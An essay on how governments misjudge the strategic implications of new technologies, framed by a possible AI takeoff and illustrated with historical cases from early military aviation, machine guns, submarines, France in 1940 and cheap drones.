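# Misjudging the strategic implications of new technology during an AI takeoff

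## The claim, and what it means to misjudge a technology

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI automates much of scientific and technological research, making progress far faster than before. Some of the resulting technologies would be weapons, and others, such as sensors, factories or codebreaking tools, would affect national power less directly. Governments would have little time to work out each technology's strategic implications, meaning how it changes who can coerce, defeat, deter or outgrow whom. They would have to judge, for example, whether a rival could now defeat them, whether their own threats were still effective, or whether a neighbour's economy was about to leave theirs behind. Leaders and the public might misjudge these implications, and some of the mistakes could lead to war.

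People disagree about whether a takeoff has already begun. The research organisation METR tracks the length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, the length grows about 17-fold in a year. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, used a stricter success rate of 80 percent and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised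 that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (September 2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (September 2026) interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they finished successfully. These measurements all come from software and AI research. A full takeoff would also show up in physics, materials science and weapons laboratories.

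### Cotton-Barratt's argument

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) argued that the risk of nuclear war, or another all-out global conflict, will rise before and during a takeoff. He observed that the present peace depends on particular circumstances. Nuclear powers can destroy each other even after absorbing an attack, so starting a war is in nobody's interest. Fast technological change could undo those circumstances or improve them, and someone who knew nothing more might think a tenfold fall in the yearly risk as likely as a tenfold rise. Cotton-Barratt found even this alarming, because the risk seems low today and a fall would bring little benefit.

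The arithmetic partly supports his claim. If the present yearly risk is p, an even chance of it becoming 0.1p or 10p gives an average of 0.5 × 0.1p + 0.5 × 10p = 5.05p, about five times the present risk. But the factor of ten is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With a factor of two, the average rises by only a quarter.

Cotton-Barratt divided the danger into "fundamental instability" and "failure to navigate". In fundamental instability, no peaceful settlement exists that everyone has an interest in keeping. This could happen if new technology destroyed second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It could also happen if one country were about to outmatch the rest of the world and could not credibly promise not to disempower the others. In a failure to navigate, a workable peace exists but leaders miss it. They may misread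 their position and hold out for better terms that they wrongly think are fair. Or the only workable settlements may be so complicated and unfamiliar that nobody identifies them, or learns to trust them, in time. Cotton-Barratt also included in this category leaders who choose war because it would benefit them personally and nations that prize sovereignty too much to cooperate, though neither case requires anyone to be mistaken.

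His central claim about mistakes was that people may not grasp the strategic implications of the newest technologies, and are even less likely to understand those of technologies they expect soon, including ones due within a year. He argued that the situation would be much harder to understand and that there would be no record of similar situations to learn from. He added that less than fully rational behaviour weakens the arguments against expecting a war, but does not imply that one will happen.

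Misjudgment also blurs Cotton-Barratt's own division, because a leader cannot tell fundamental instability from a false belief in it. He allowed that people might start a war because they wrongly believed no peaceful settlement was possible.

Cotton-Barratt classified all this as irrational decision-making, but the label fits awkwardly because he also wrote that people might make big errors while acting in ways that looked reasonable. Someone who reads limited evidence carefully and reaches the wrong conclusion is not obviously irrational. He based the claim on reasoning rather than on cases, and said he did not hold firmly to any particular estimate of the absolute risk. Testing the claim against history requires a standard for what counts as failing to grasp a technology.

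### Five ways to be wrong

A misperception is a belief about the strategic situation that departs from what the evidence available at the time supported. A leader can therefore misperceive and still turn out right by luck, or judge the evidence well and turn out wrong. Expecting a useless technology to win wars is a misperception, and so is dismissing a decisive weapon.

A belief about a new technology can be wrong about when it will arrive, what it can do, how people will use it, how fast it will spread, or how it will affect the balance of power. Examples of each mistake can be found in the early years of military flight, which the historian Simon House traces from 1903 to 1915 in *Three-dimensional Warfare* (2019).

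Between 1892 and 1894 the French War Ministry gave the engineer Clément Ader 550,000 francs to build a steerable flying machine that would carry passengers or explosives at 55 kilometres an hour. No engine of the period was light and powerful enough, and the ministry gave up in 1898. It had quite a good idea of what aircraft would eventually do, but it asked for one about fifteen years too early.

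Capability means what a technology can do, as distinct from how people will use it and what will follow. In August 1912 two German army corps tried aeroplanes in a reconnaissance exercise. One side's machines never appeared, and the other side's had eight engine failures before they got near the enemy. An officer who had counted on the aeroplanes to find the enemy that week would have overrated what they could do, even if he was right that they were for scouting.

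How a technology will be used is harder to foresee than how well it will perform, because its use depends on other people's ideas. An aeroplane that can stay up for an hour may be used to scout, to drop things, or to watch where shells land and report back to the gunners. The last is an operational concept, a worked-out way of using a weapon with other forces to achieve a military result. It needs gunners, signals and practice as well as an aircraft, and nobody could have deduced it from the engine's horsepower.

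Anyone who assumed France would keep its lead in military aviation misjudged how the technology would spread. In October 1911 a British officer, Lieutenant Ralph Glyn, reported that France had between 200 and 220 military aeroplanes and that the Germans had fallen well behind. He was right; Germany had 30 at the end of that year. But by the end of 1913 the German army had procured 628, including trainers, and House concluded that in August 1914 it fielded a larger and more useful air force than the French.

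Glyn also made a claim of the fifth kind, about the relative power of armies. He wrote that the Germans had realised aeroplanes had improved the French army's fighting efficiency by at least twenty percent. Checking this would require knowing how many aircraft each side would have when war came, what commanders would do with the information, and how the enemy would adapt. A person can be right about a technology's arrival, capability, use and spread and still be wrong about its effect on relative power, and it is the belief about relative power that a government acts on when it decides whether to threaten, concede or attack.

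### Surprise and misperception

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, addresses many of the same problems under the name "strategic technological surprise". It defines such a surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The person surprised must be a decision maker responsible for the relevant policy. The paper sorts surprises into six categories that follow the life of a technology, and most of these correspond to the five errors.

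| What a person can get wrong | Nearest category in Langan Riekhof and Lin | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| When it arrives | Timing of an innovation | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in August 1949, years ahead of American estimates |
| What it can do | Emergence of revolutionary science or technology | Penicillin |
| How people will use it | Unintended and novel applications | Hobby drones that spot for artillery and drop grenades in Ukraine |
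| How fast it spreads | Unexpected diffusion and adoption | Facebook, from college network to global news source in about a decade |
| What it does to the balance of power | Secondary implications; compounding and cascading effects | The printing press; the internet |

The bottom row fits least well. The printing press did eventually overturn power structures within societies, but its category also includes asbestos and plastic waste, so it is too broad to isolate the question of who can now defeat or deter whom. That question is instead partly built into the definition of a surprise, which must alter a strategic domain.

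A deeper difference is that a misperception is a belief rather than an event. An official may be convinced for ten years that a rival is close to a superweapon, and spend accordingly, without anything happening that would surprise him. A list of surprises therefore tends to leave out false alarms, although Langan Riekhof and Lin did count the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the 2003 invasion among the older, non-technological kinds of strategic surprise. They also call a surprise strategic if it warrants a major response, and they accepted that this leaves the label partly to policymakers' discretion. A government that dismissed a real shift in power might then have had no strategic surprise, even though it had badly misjudged the shift.

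Their main case helps pin down the word "available" in the definition of misperception. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because publications, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. Officials were not talking often enough to the people who followed it. It seems fair to call information available if someone in the officials' position could have learned it by asking the obvious experts, and by this test the assumption about China was a misperception. Counting only what had reached their desks would mean they made no mistake, which seems too generous, but it would be unfair to include secrets they had no means of discovering.

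Langan Riekhof and Lin also suggested that the greatest risk may lie less in failing to forecast particular advances than in failing to anticipate unplanned uses and long-run disruption. They chose their historical cases to illustrate the categories, so this is an informed judgment rather than a tally of cases. They agree with Cotton-Barratt that knowing a technology exists is often the easy part.

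### Failures of other kinds

Some forecasts fail although they were reasonable. In 1907 a German airship, the Zeppelin LZ3, flew 350 kilometres in under eight hours. The first cross-country flight by an aeroplane, in October 1908, covered 30 kilometres. The German War Ministry wanted long-range reconnaissance, so investing in airships was reasonable on the evidence, even though aeroplanes later proved better. By early 1912 the evidence had changed. France had used aeroplanes successfully in large manoeuvres, and the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, asked for 112 more. The ministry bought 34, chiefly, House suspected, because it had the Zeppelin. Its preference for airships had been sound in 1908, but by holding to it as the evidence changed, the ministry was well on the way to misperceiving the technology.

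Other disputes come from values. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, one government wants nobody to build powerful AI and another wants to build it. Both may understand the technology, the timetable and the military consequences perfectly well. One test is to imagine giving both sides the same facts. If they would still disagree, neither side is misperceiving anything, and better analysis will not bring them together. Real disputes often mix values with disagreements about facts, since people who dislike an outcome also tend to find reasons to think it unlikely.

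Deception is harder to classify. Langan Riekhof and Lin recounted that Russia disguised its military preparations as training exercises before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An observer who believed the disguise was wrong, but if it was good, his belief fit what he could see. The deceiver is at fault unless other evidence was available to expose the trick. The American intelligence estimate of 2002, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, is a borderline case. It was based on Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his record of deception and his obstruction of inspectors. Those were real reasons for suspicion, but whether they were enough to support the conclusion is a separate question.

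Some people understand a change and still do nothing, or do the wrong thing. The French lost their lead in the air this way. After the Reims air show of August 1909, the army's artillery and engineering directorates both saw at once that aeroplanes had military value. They then fought over which of them should control aviation, and House blamed that rivalry for the wasted advantage. Nobody involved had misjudged the aeroplane, so the delay counts as institutional lag, the time between clear evidence of a change and an organisation's revised plans, forces or laws. Langan Riekhof and Lin cited the failure to prepare for COVID-19 despite many warnings of a pandemic, and complained that reviews focused on failures of warning let policymakers avoid blame for their own inaction. Yet their category of surprise includes leaders who ignored good warnings because the news did not suit their agenda.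 Whether those leaders meet the definition of misperception depends on whether they disbelieved the warnings or believed them and preferred to spend the money on something else.

### Foch and the aeroplane

The best-known example of a commander who misjudged a new weapon is Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme commander of the Allied armies in the First World War. He supposedly said that aviation was fine as a sport, but "as an instrument of war, it is worthless". Great Aviation Quotes' *Air Power*, a web collection, dates this to 1911, describes Foch as a professor of strategy at the French staff college, the École supérieure de guerre, and gives no source. Citacoes.in's *Frases de Ferdinand Foch* has another version, in which aeroplanes are interesting toys of no military value. It also gives the date as 1911, and it cites a popular science book from 1998. Neither page traces the remark to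 a speech, a letter or a witness.

The date is also hard to reconcile with the title. According to Theatrum Belli's *Ferdinand Foch, maréchal de France*, Foch commanded the college, rather than only teaching there, for four years from 1907.

The evidence for Foch's attitude is slightly better than the evidence for his words. Theatrum Belli's *1911*, an article about Ader, reprints part of a preface that General Jean Fleury, then chief of staff of the French air force, wrote for a 1990 edition of Ader's book on military aviation. Fleury wrote that at the end of 1910 the commander of the École de guerre was still far from convinced that flight could be more than a sport, even after field exercises had shown what aeroplanes might do. He did not name the commander, but Foch held the post. Fleury was writing eighty years later, in praise of Ader as a prophet of air power, and a stubborn general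 suited his story. Even so, Foch probably was sceptical in late 1910, though exactly what he said, and when, remains unknown.

If he did say it, was it a misperception? The exercises were the French army's autumn manoeuvres in Picardy in September 1910. Each side had four aeroplanes, the umpires had two more, and the pilots scouted and spotted for the artillery. House called the aircraft a great success and noted that the British magazine *Flight* saw an urgent need to revise all accepted tactics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Influence of Airpower on the Marne* reports that General Pierre Roques, who had supplied the machines, declared aeroplanes as indispensable to armies as cannons and rifles. Roques became head of a new inspectorate of military aviation that October, so he had a professional interest in aeroplanes being judged useful.

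Army leaders drew a less favourable conclusion from the same manoeuvres, according to Hydroretro's *Le Grand Concours d’Aviation Militaire de Reims 1911*. They judged that the aeroplanes of 1910 were sporting machines not built for war, though they could be used for observation without modification. A competition for military aircraft followed at Reims in 1911. *Les sports aériens* (Robène, 2013) found that aviation was still widely seen as a sport on the eve of the war, while the French army watched it with cautious interest.

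These accounts conflict less than they first seem to. It was fair to call the aeroplane of 1910 a sporting machine, but not to call it worthless in war once officers had watched it scout and spot for guns. By the autumn of 1911, when Glyn counted more than two hundred French military aeroplanes, calling it worthless would have been very hard to defend. Whether the remark was a misjudgment therefore depends partly on when it was made. Before Picardy, it would have been a pessimistic forecast based on little evidence, and afterwards it would have been a misperception, mainly about use. It also matters whether the remark was about existing aircraft or future ones, since a general could dismiss the machines of the day without predicting anything about those of 1914. If Foch did doubt the future of aircraft, he later changed his mind. WW1HA's *Special Topics* sets the remark beside one from 1926,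 in which he called the potential of large-scale air attack "almost incalculable".

### The minister who said ten percent

In a hypothetical case, a defence minister's advisers ask her in January whether, by December, a rival will have a sensor network that can track missile submarines. She puts the chance at 10 percent. The rival switches the network on in October, and the newspapers write that she failed to foresee it.

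Events given a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten, and this may have been that one time. The event is still some evidence against her estimate. If a colleague had said 60 percent, what happened was six times as likely on his estimate as on hers. But it would take a long run of cases to show that her figure was unreasonable, and ministers seldom face even twenty comparable events. Had she given 10 percent to twenty unrelated events, about two should have happened. If eight did, the odds of that by chance would be roughly 4 in 10,000, and something would be wrong with her judgment.

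Whether she misjudged the technology depends on the evidence in her file in January. If the file held photographs of the sensors being tested in deep water, her estimate of 10 percent was too low, and would have been even if the network had never worked. If it held only one ambiguous intercept, she may have judged well.

Whether she should have prepared is a separate question. Suppose the loss of hidden submarines would set her country back 100 units, and a precaution that set it back 4 would have prevented the loss. A 10 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10, which is more than 4, so she should have taken the precaution. If she didn't because the loss would probably never happen, she understood the technology well enough but made a bad decision with what she knew.

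Almost nobody judges ministers this way, because the outcome is already known by the time anyone asks. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They notice the evidence that pointed to the actual outcome and lose sight of the evidence that pointed elsewhere. Langan Riekhof and Lin observed that scientific breakthroughs can be difficult to tell from error at the moment of discovery. The discovery of prions in 1982 challenged the dominant view that an infectious agent must contain DNA or RNA. Cold fusion, a claim to have produced nuclear fusion under ordinary conditions, challenged what physicists believed about temperature. Prions turned out to be real but cold fusion did not, so an official who had dismissed both for contradicting settled science would now look foolish about prions and sensible about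 cold fusion.

Collectors of quotations make this worse by keeping the remarks of sceptics who were wrong, and the wording may well get sharper as people repeat it. Alongside the Foch quotation, Great Aviation Quotes lists one in which General Douglas Haig tells British officers in 1914 that only cavalry could reconnoitre, and adds that a historian found its original source unclear as well. The same page includes a 1917 letter in which Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother had expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible, which was at least as large an error as the one attributed to Foch.

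Hindsight also flatters forecasters. Fleury wrote in his preface that a forecast becomes a prophecy only after it comes true. Ader had imagined legions of aircraft sealing mountain passes and stopping an army corps. An article at Theatrum Belli calls him a visionary for this, but reports finding no trace of French pilots fighting that way in the First World War.

One partial remedy is to look for other people who had the same evidence at the same time. Roques and the head of the École de guerre could draw on the same manoeuvres and formed opposite opinions, which shows at least that the better opinion could be reached from the evidence available. But among enough observers somebody will always turn out right, so an observer's reasons have to count for more than his success. Papers written before the outcome are valuable because they record those reasons. When Moltke pressed for more aircraft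 in December 1912, he cited by number and date two reports from that autumn, by the inspectors of the German artillery, on how observation from the air would help officers control their fire. A reader can still ask whether those reports supported his request without considering what happened in 1914.

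## Weapons in service whose effect was underestimated

Governments have misjudged what weapons would do in a large war even when they owned them or had watched others use them. Military aeroplanes were only a few years old when French generals disagreed about them, but the machine gun had been in service for almost thirty years by 1914, and every European general staff knew how fast it fired. Much the same is true of the submarine in 1914, the tank in 1940 and the cheap drone in the 2020s.

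### Machine guns and quick-firing guns before 1914

Hiram Maxim invented his machine gun in 1884. It used its own recoil to eject each spent cartridge and load the next, and it fired 550 to 600 rounds a minute. From the late 1890s, armies adopted quick-firing field guns, whose barrels slid back on the carriage and returned to their place after each shot, so the crew did not have to push the gun forward and aim again. The French 75-millimetre gun of 1897 could fire fifteen or more shells a minute.

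Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had spent eight years on the subject, made the fullest forecast of what such weapons would do. In *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), the English abridgment of his six-volume study, he argued that war between the great powers had become impossible. He meant that governments might still try it, but armies could no longer fight it through to a result, economies could not sustain it, and the attempt would end in catastrophe for every existing political system.

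His military argument started from the range of weapons. He noted that cold steel caused only about one percent of German deaths in the Franco-German War of 1870–71, and that the rifles and guns of the 1890s were far deadlier than those of 1870. He expected attackers to try the old way of fighting at first, suffer terrible slaughter, and then give up, leaving a stalemate that would drain both sides. Slippery Elm's *blàr anam* reproduces the passage in which he predicted "a great war of entrenchments" and told soldiers they would need a spade as much as a rifle.

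At Bloch's request, the Russian emperor had a council of military experts examine the book, and by Bloch's account they recommended it to all staff officers. They disagreed strongly with him only about the bayonet, which General Mikhail Dragomirov, a veteran, still expected to decide battles. Bloch said that officers he met in many countries broadly accepted his picture of future fighting, but not his conclusion that war had become impossible.

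During the war he became known as a prophet. Wells, in *What is Coming?*, honoured him above all other forecasters, and *A True Forecast*, a newspaper item of 7 November 1918, reprinted his prediction of stalemate four days before the armistice. He had foreseen the trenches and the economic strain, and four empires did collapse. But he expected armies to stop attacking once they had learned their lesson, and they kept attacking for four years.

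Armies could check his reasoning against the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. At Port Arthur the Russians defended trenches with barbed wire, artillery and Maxim machine guns. The Japanese had machine guns too, 24 to a division according to American Rifleman's *The Guns of Port Arthur*, but each weighed 52 pounds without its tripod and was hard to carry forward in an assault. Japan lost nearly 58,000 men killed, wounded or missing in taking the fortress.

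Historians disagree about how much foreign armies learned from this. History Today's *Port Arthur Revisited* holds that they learned almost nothing, partly through ignorance and partly to protect traditional interests such as the cavalry. Wenger's *Lessons Not Learned* also found that the many analysts on both sides of the front failed to draw the necessary conclusions. HistoryNet calls it laughable to think that the generals missed the lessons, because every great power sent observers, whose reports staff officers studied in great detail.

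The reports themselves resolve much of this disagreement, because they described both trenches defended with machine guns and Japanese infantry attacking those trenches and winning. Kenny (2017), in *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War*, found that a consensus formed on the continent that firepower had grown, but brave troops who accepted heavy casualties would still succeed. He cited the historian Spencer Jones, who argued that armies mostly used the war to confirm what they already thought. The war was also easy to discount because it was fought so far away and a rising Asian state had beaten one of the weaker European powers.

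In France the belief in the offensive became doctrine. Colonel Louis de Grandmaison advocated all-out attack in lectures at the staff college in 1911, and the field regulations of 1913 made the offensive the army's only law. British officers expressed the belief more mildly. At a General Staff conference in 1910, Brigadier General Launcelot Kiggell said victory was "won actually by the bayonet, or by the fear of it", and he thought the war in Manchuria had proved this beyond doubt.

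Some of their colleagues read the same evidence differently. After a lecturer at Aldershot praised the bayonet in March 1911, a Captain Wetherell objected that it would be madness to send men against fifty massed machine guns. He expected manoeuvre, digging in and intense fire to win future battles. Captain R. V. K. Applin, who had taught machine-gunnery in South Africa, concluded from the Manchurian reports that the guns were often the predominant factor when officers handled them well, and otherwise wasted ammunition. By Applin's account, the War Office asked a general to review his 1910 book, and the general advised putting it away for ten years because it was ahead of its time. The American army bought most of the first edition as a textbook.

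Sceptics of the machine gun had some evidence. In the Boer War of 1899–1902 British machine guns often jammed, and at the Modder River Boer fire destroyed the Scots Guards' guns in less than five minutes. The guns also did badly against scattered men behind cover. That was a reason to doubt their value in attack, but it gave little reason to think infantry could safely advance on them.

A lack of money may partly explain why the British army had so few machine guns. The School of Musketry asked in 1909 for six per battalion instead of two. When the army refused, the school trained riflemen to fire about fifteen aimed shots a minute instead. The official history blamed the Treasury. Kenny preferred the account of another historian, Dominick Graham, who found that a War Office finance official had offered the chief of the General Staff more guns and that he had turned them down. If Graham is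 right, the shortage came from a belief about the weapon. Still, the army had limited money, most military spending went to the navy, and the artillery had priority over the infantry.

The armies of 1914 knew the machine gun's capability, especially in defence, but they misjudged how to use it and, more seriously, the balance between attacker and defender. Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 was fair evidence that infantry could take trenches, but the casualties at Port Arthur suggested that an army could not sustain such attacks along a whole front. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914. The British army suffered 57,470 casualties, including 19,240 dead, on 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme.

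Artillery caused more of the First World War's casualties than machine guns did. *No Man's Land, Part II* (2021) warns against the popular idea that machine-gun fire simply made assaults over open ground impossible, and adds that the generals tried many solutions. With enough shells, attackers could often take the first line of trenches, but they then had to bring men and guns forward across ruined ground while the defenders brought up reserves by rail. The stalemate Bloch predicted was real, even though armies could reach the enemy's trenches, because until late in the war they could not turn a local success into a large one.

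Experience persuaded the British army of the machine gun's value after Applin's lectures had failed to. The army formed a Machine Gun Corps in October 1915. According to the military writer J. F. C. Fuller, the number of automatic weapons in a division rose from 24 at the start of the war to more than 500 by 1918. At Messines in 1917, Applin's 280 machine guns fired over the heads of the advancing infantry, a method he had tested in South Africa in 1904. Douglas Haig, the British commander-in-chief, made such barrages a standard part of his offensives from then on.

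### The remark attributed to Haig

Haig supposedly called the machine gun "a much over-rated weapon" and thought two per battalion more than enough. Kenny traced the story to the memoirs of C. D. Baker-Carr, who had campaigned during the war for four guns per battalion. Baker-Carr wrote that an unnamed army commander had given this opinion when headquarters asked for views. Basil Liddell Hart, a military historian, attributed it to Haig in 1930. When a journalist challenged him in *The Field* in 1934, Liddell Hart answered that Baker-Carr had privately told him it was Haig. A. J. P. Taylor repeated the quotation in his popular 1963 history of the war.

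The replies to headquarters survive in the Tank Museum at Bovington. In April 1915 Haig wrote that the machine-gun detachments were doing excellent work and that "at least four machine guns are required with each battalion". But he opposed taking guns from battalions to form separate companies, the reform Baker-Carr wanted, and this may be why he came to be seen as an enemy of the weapon. The closest thing to hostility in the file came from a staff officer, Colonel Frederick Maurice, who doubted that new companies were worth the training they would need in the middle of a war.

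Kenny was defending the thesis that Haig encouraged innovation, but the letter directly addresses the number of guns and contradicts the quotation. Haig almost certainly did not hold the opinion the quotation attributes to him. Kiggell's speech and the refusal of six guns per battalion are better evidence that generals underrated machine guns before 1914.

### The submarine

A submarine of 1914 spent most of its time on the surface, where it ran on oil or paraffin engines. It could travel under water on batteries, slowly and for a few hours at a time, and fire a torpedo at a ship many times its size without being seen. The customary rules for attacking merchant ships were awkward for submarines, because they required a warship to stop the vessel, examine its cargo, and see the crew to safety before sinking it.

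Admiral John Fisher, who had retired as professional head of the Royal Navy in 1910, thought the rules on capturing merchant ships would break down in a war. In a paper to the government, he pointed out that a submarine had no spare men to put aboard a captured ship and could not escort her into port, so it could only sink her. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, answered on 1 January 1914: "I do not believe this would ever be done by a civilised Power."

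Fisher and Churchill agreed about the submarine's capabilities. Fisher reasoned from what a small crew could physically do, and Churchill from what a respectable government would allow, so Churchill's mistake was about how submarines would be used. It is harder to say whether his view went against the evidence. No navy had ever waged a submarine campaign against merchant ships, so Fisher had no precedent, but his argument was good and Churchill had no technical answer to it. Germany had not planned for such a campaign either, and began the war with fewer than thirty submarines fit for service.

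The Royal Navy also underrated the danger to its warships from submarines. On 22 September 1914 three old armoured cruisers, *Aboukir*, *Hogue* and *Cressy*, were patrolling off the Dutch coast on a straight course at about ten knots. Bad weather had driven off their destroyers. The German submarine *U-9*, with a crew of fewer than thirty, torpedoed *Aboukir*. Her captain thought she had hit a mine, and the other two ships came close and stopped to pick up survivors. *U-9* then sank both. The attacks lasted about an hour and a half and killed 1,459 men.

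There had been a warning on 5 September, when another submarine torpedoed and sank the cruiser *Pathfinder*, killing some 250 men. On 18 September Churchill had advised withdrawing the old cruisers from that patrol, though he seems to have been thinking mainly of German surface ships. This error was about what submarines could do, and it was soon corrected when the Admiralty ordered large ships not to stop for a torpedoed companion.

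The question of what to do about merchant ships took much longer to settle. Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915, and that May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people. Protests from neutral countries, above all the United States, then made Germany restrain its submarines for long periods, so Churchill's faith in civilised restraint was partly justified for a while. Germany began unrestricted attacks on 1 February 1917, and in April submarines sank around 860,000 tons of shipping.

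The obvious remedy was to sail ships in convoy with an escort. The Admiralty had resisted this, partly because it believed there were too many sailings to protect. Its published figures showed some 2,500 arrivals a week, but they included every small coastal vessel, and only about 140 were ocean-going ships. After the losses of April 1917 the navy began regular convoys, and sinkings fell. Submarines had destroyed roughly 5,000 merchant ships by the end of the war. Fisher had been right about what the enemy would do, but wrong to think that reprisal was the only defence.

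### France in 1940

In the spring of 1940 both sides in the west had tanks, radios and aircraft. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995), counted about 4,200 Allied tanks against 2,400 German ones, and many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. But most German tanks had a radio receiver, while many French ones had no radio. One man in the typical French turret had to command the tank and also load and fire its gun.

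The Germans put their tanks into ten armoured divisions with their own infantry, engineers and artillery. A commander near the front could redirect a moving column by radio, and dive-bombers could partly replace heavy guns that had not caught up. France also had armoured formations, but it spread many of its tanks among the infantry. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore class the German tanks and radios as a new application of existing weapons. The French mistake also concerned how the weapons were used.

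French doctrine was a considered response to the previous war. In what the army called the methodical battle, senior commanders controlled each step of an advance, and the infantry moved only as far as its artillery could cover it, then waited for the guns to come up. Kenny cites it as a case of innovation driven by high command with disastrous results. He also reports the political scientist Barry Posen's view that France's losses in winning the war of 1914–1918 had pushed its statesmen towards a defensive doctrine, which the army readily accepted. The method would have made good sense against the German army of 1918, but it needed days for decisions that the French army had to make in hours in 1940.

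French leaders had some evidence of this. German armour had overrun much of Poland in September 1939, although that could be blamed on Polish weakness. In January 1940 Charles de Gaulle, then a colonel, sent a warning about mechanised war to some eighty officials and generals. Earlier, in 1938, General André Prételat had run a map exercise in which German forces came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the high command considered very difficult for tanks, and reached the river Meuse in 60 hours. His superior, Maurice Gamelin, thought Prételat had assumed the worst case.

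Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 and reached the Meuse on the 12th. Its troops crossed the river the next day, after hours of bombing around Sedan, and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best Allied armies, which were in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Estimates of French military deaths range from about 50,000 to 90,000, and Germany took well over 1.5 million prisoners.

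Marc Bloch, a medieval historian and no relation to Jan Bloch, had managed fuel supplies for the French First Army. He wrote *Strange Defeat* in the summer of 1940, and it was published in 1946, after the Germans had shot him for his work in the Resistance. He thought the German victory was an intellectual one. The Germans had built their war around speed, he wrote, while French commanders still thought in the distances and timetables of 1918. French headquarters therefore kept choosing new positions so close to the enemy that the Germans would arrive before the defenders were ready. He also blamed the schools, the unions, the press and the middle classes.

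Later historians have found less to admire in German planning. Frieser argued that Germany went to war in the west without a finished concept of *Blitzkrieg*. Most of its army marched on foot with horse-drawn wagons, and many of its generals considered the plan a reckless gamble. The dash to the Channel owed much to commanders such as Heinz Guderian who exceeded their orders. In *The Breaking Point* (1990), Robert Doughty gave much of the credit for the victory at Sedan to infantry and engineers. In *Strange Victory* (2000), Ernest May argued that the Allies were strong enough to win and had reason for confidence, but failed to see where the main attack was coming and reacted too slowly.

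On these accounts, the French can hardly be blamed for not studying a German concept that did not yet exist in finished form. But Prételat's exercise, which used only maps and vehicles everyone knew about, had shown them how fast the enemy might come, and they had still left the Sedan sector to weak divisions. They had also built an army that was slow to recover from mistakes. None of this changed before the fighting began, and the six-week campaign was too short for reform.

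### Cheap drones from 2020 to 2026

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh. It flew Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which carry a camera and small guided weapons and can stay up for many hours. It also used Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until an operator finds a target and then dive into it. Azerbaijan sent old An-2 biplanes over the front without pilots to get Armenian air-defence crews to reveal their positions. The Armenian side had more than 200 tanks destroyed or captured. More than 6,000 soldiers died across both sides.

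In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues disputed the view, popularized by videos of exploding tanks, that drones had transformed war. They examined Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and argued that drones did well against air defences that were outdated, few or badly coordinated. They saw air war as still a contest between hiding and finding, in which the less skilled side suffers whatever it flies. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military methods, argued similarly in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that tank losses in Ukraine were not out of line with those of the world wars, and that troops who used cover and combined their weapons well still did better than those who did not.

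Caution was reasonable on the evidence of 2020, but drones became much harder to play down as the war in Ukraine went on. Scharre (2026), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, reports that they now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did, and that constant drone surveillance makes it hard for either side to gather forces for an attack. Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years with drone boats and anti-ship missiles. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions.

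In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, July/August 2026), Scharre argues that the United States is losing the technological lead it has relied on since early in the Cold War, because drones and AI both spread too quickly for anyone to keep them to themselves.

Scharre's main new evidence is the war with Iran, which lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. When he wrote, the Iranian government was still in power and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

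A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, so each interception costs the defender between 114 and 571 times what the attacker spent. This ratio somewhat overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the interception also saves whatever the drone would have hit. The shrinking stocks are a more serious problem. The United States used roughly half its Patriot missiles in the war and between 50 and 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, and replacing them will take years.

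Not all of this damage supports a claim about cheap drones. By Scharre's own account, missiles destroyed an E-3 early-warning aircraft, worth $300 million and one of very few left, and struck five refuelling aircraft. Iran's control of a narrow strait is also partly due to geography. The war showed that a weaker state can now hurt a much stronger one far behind the front, but not how much of that ability comes from drones rather than missiles.

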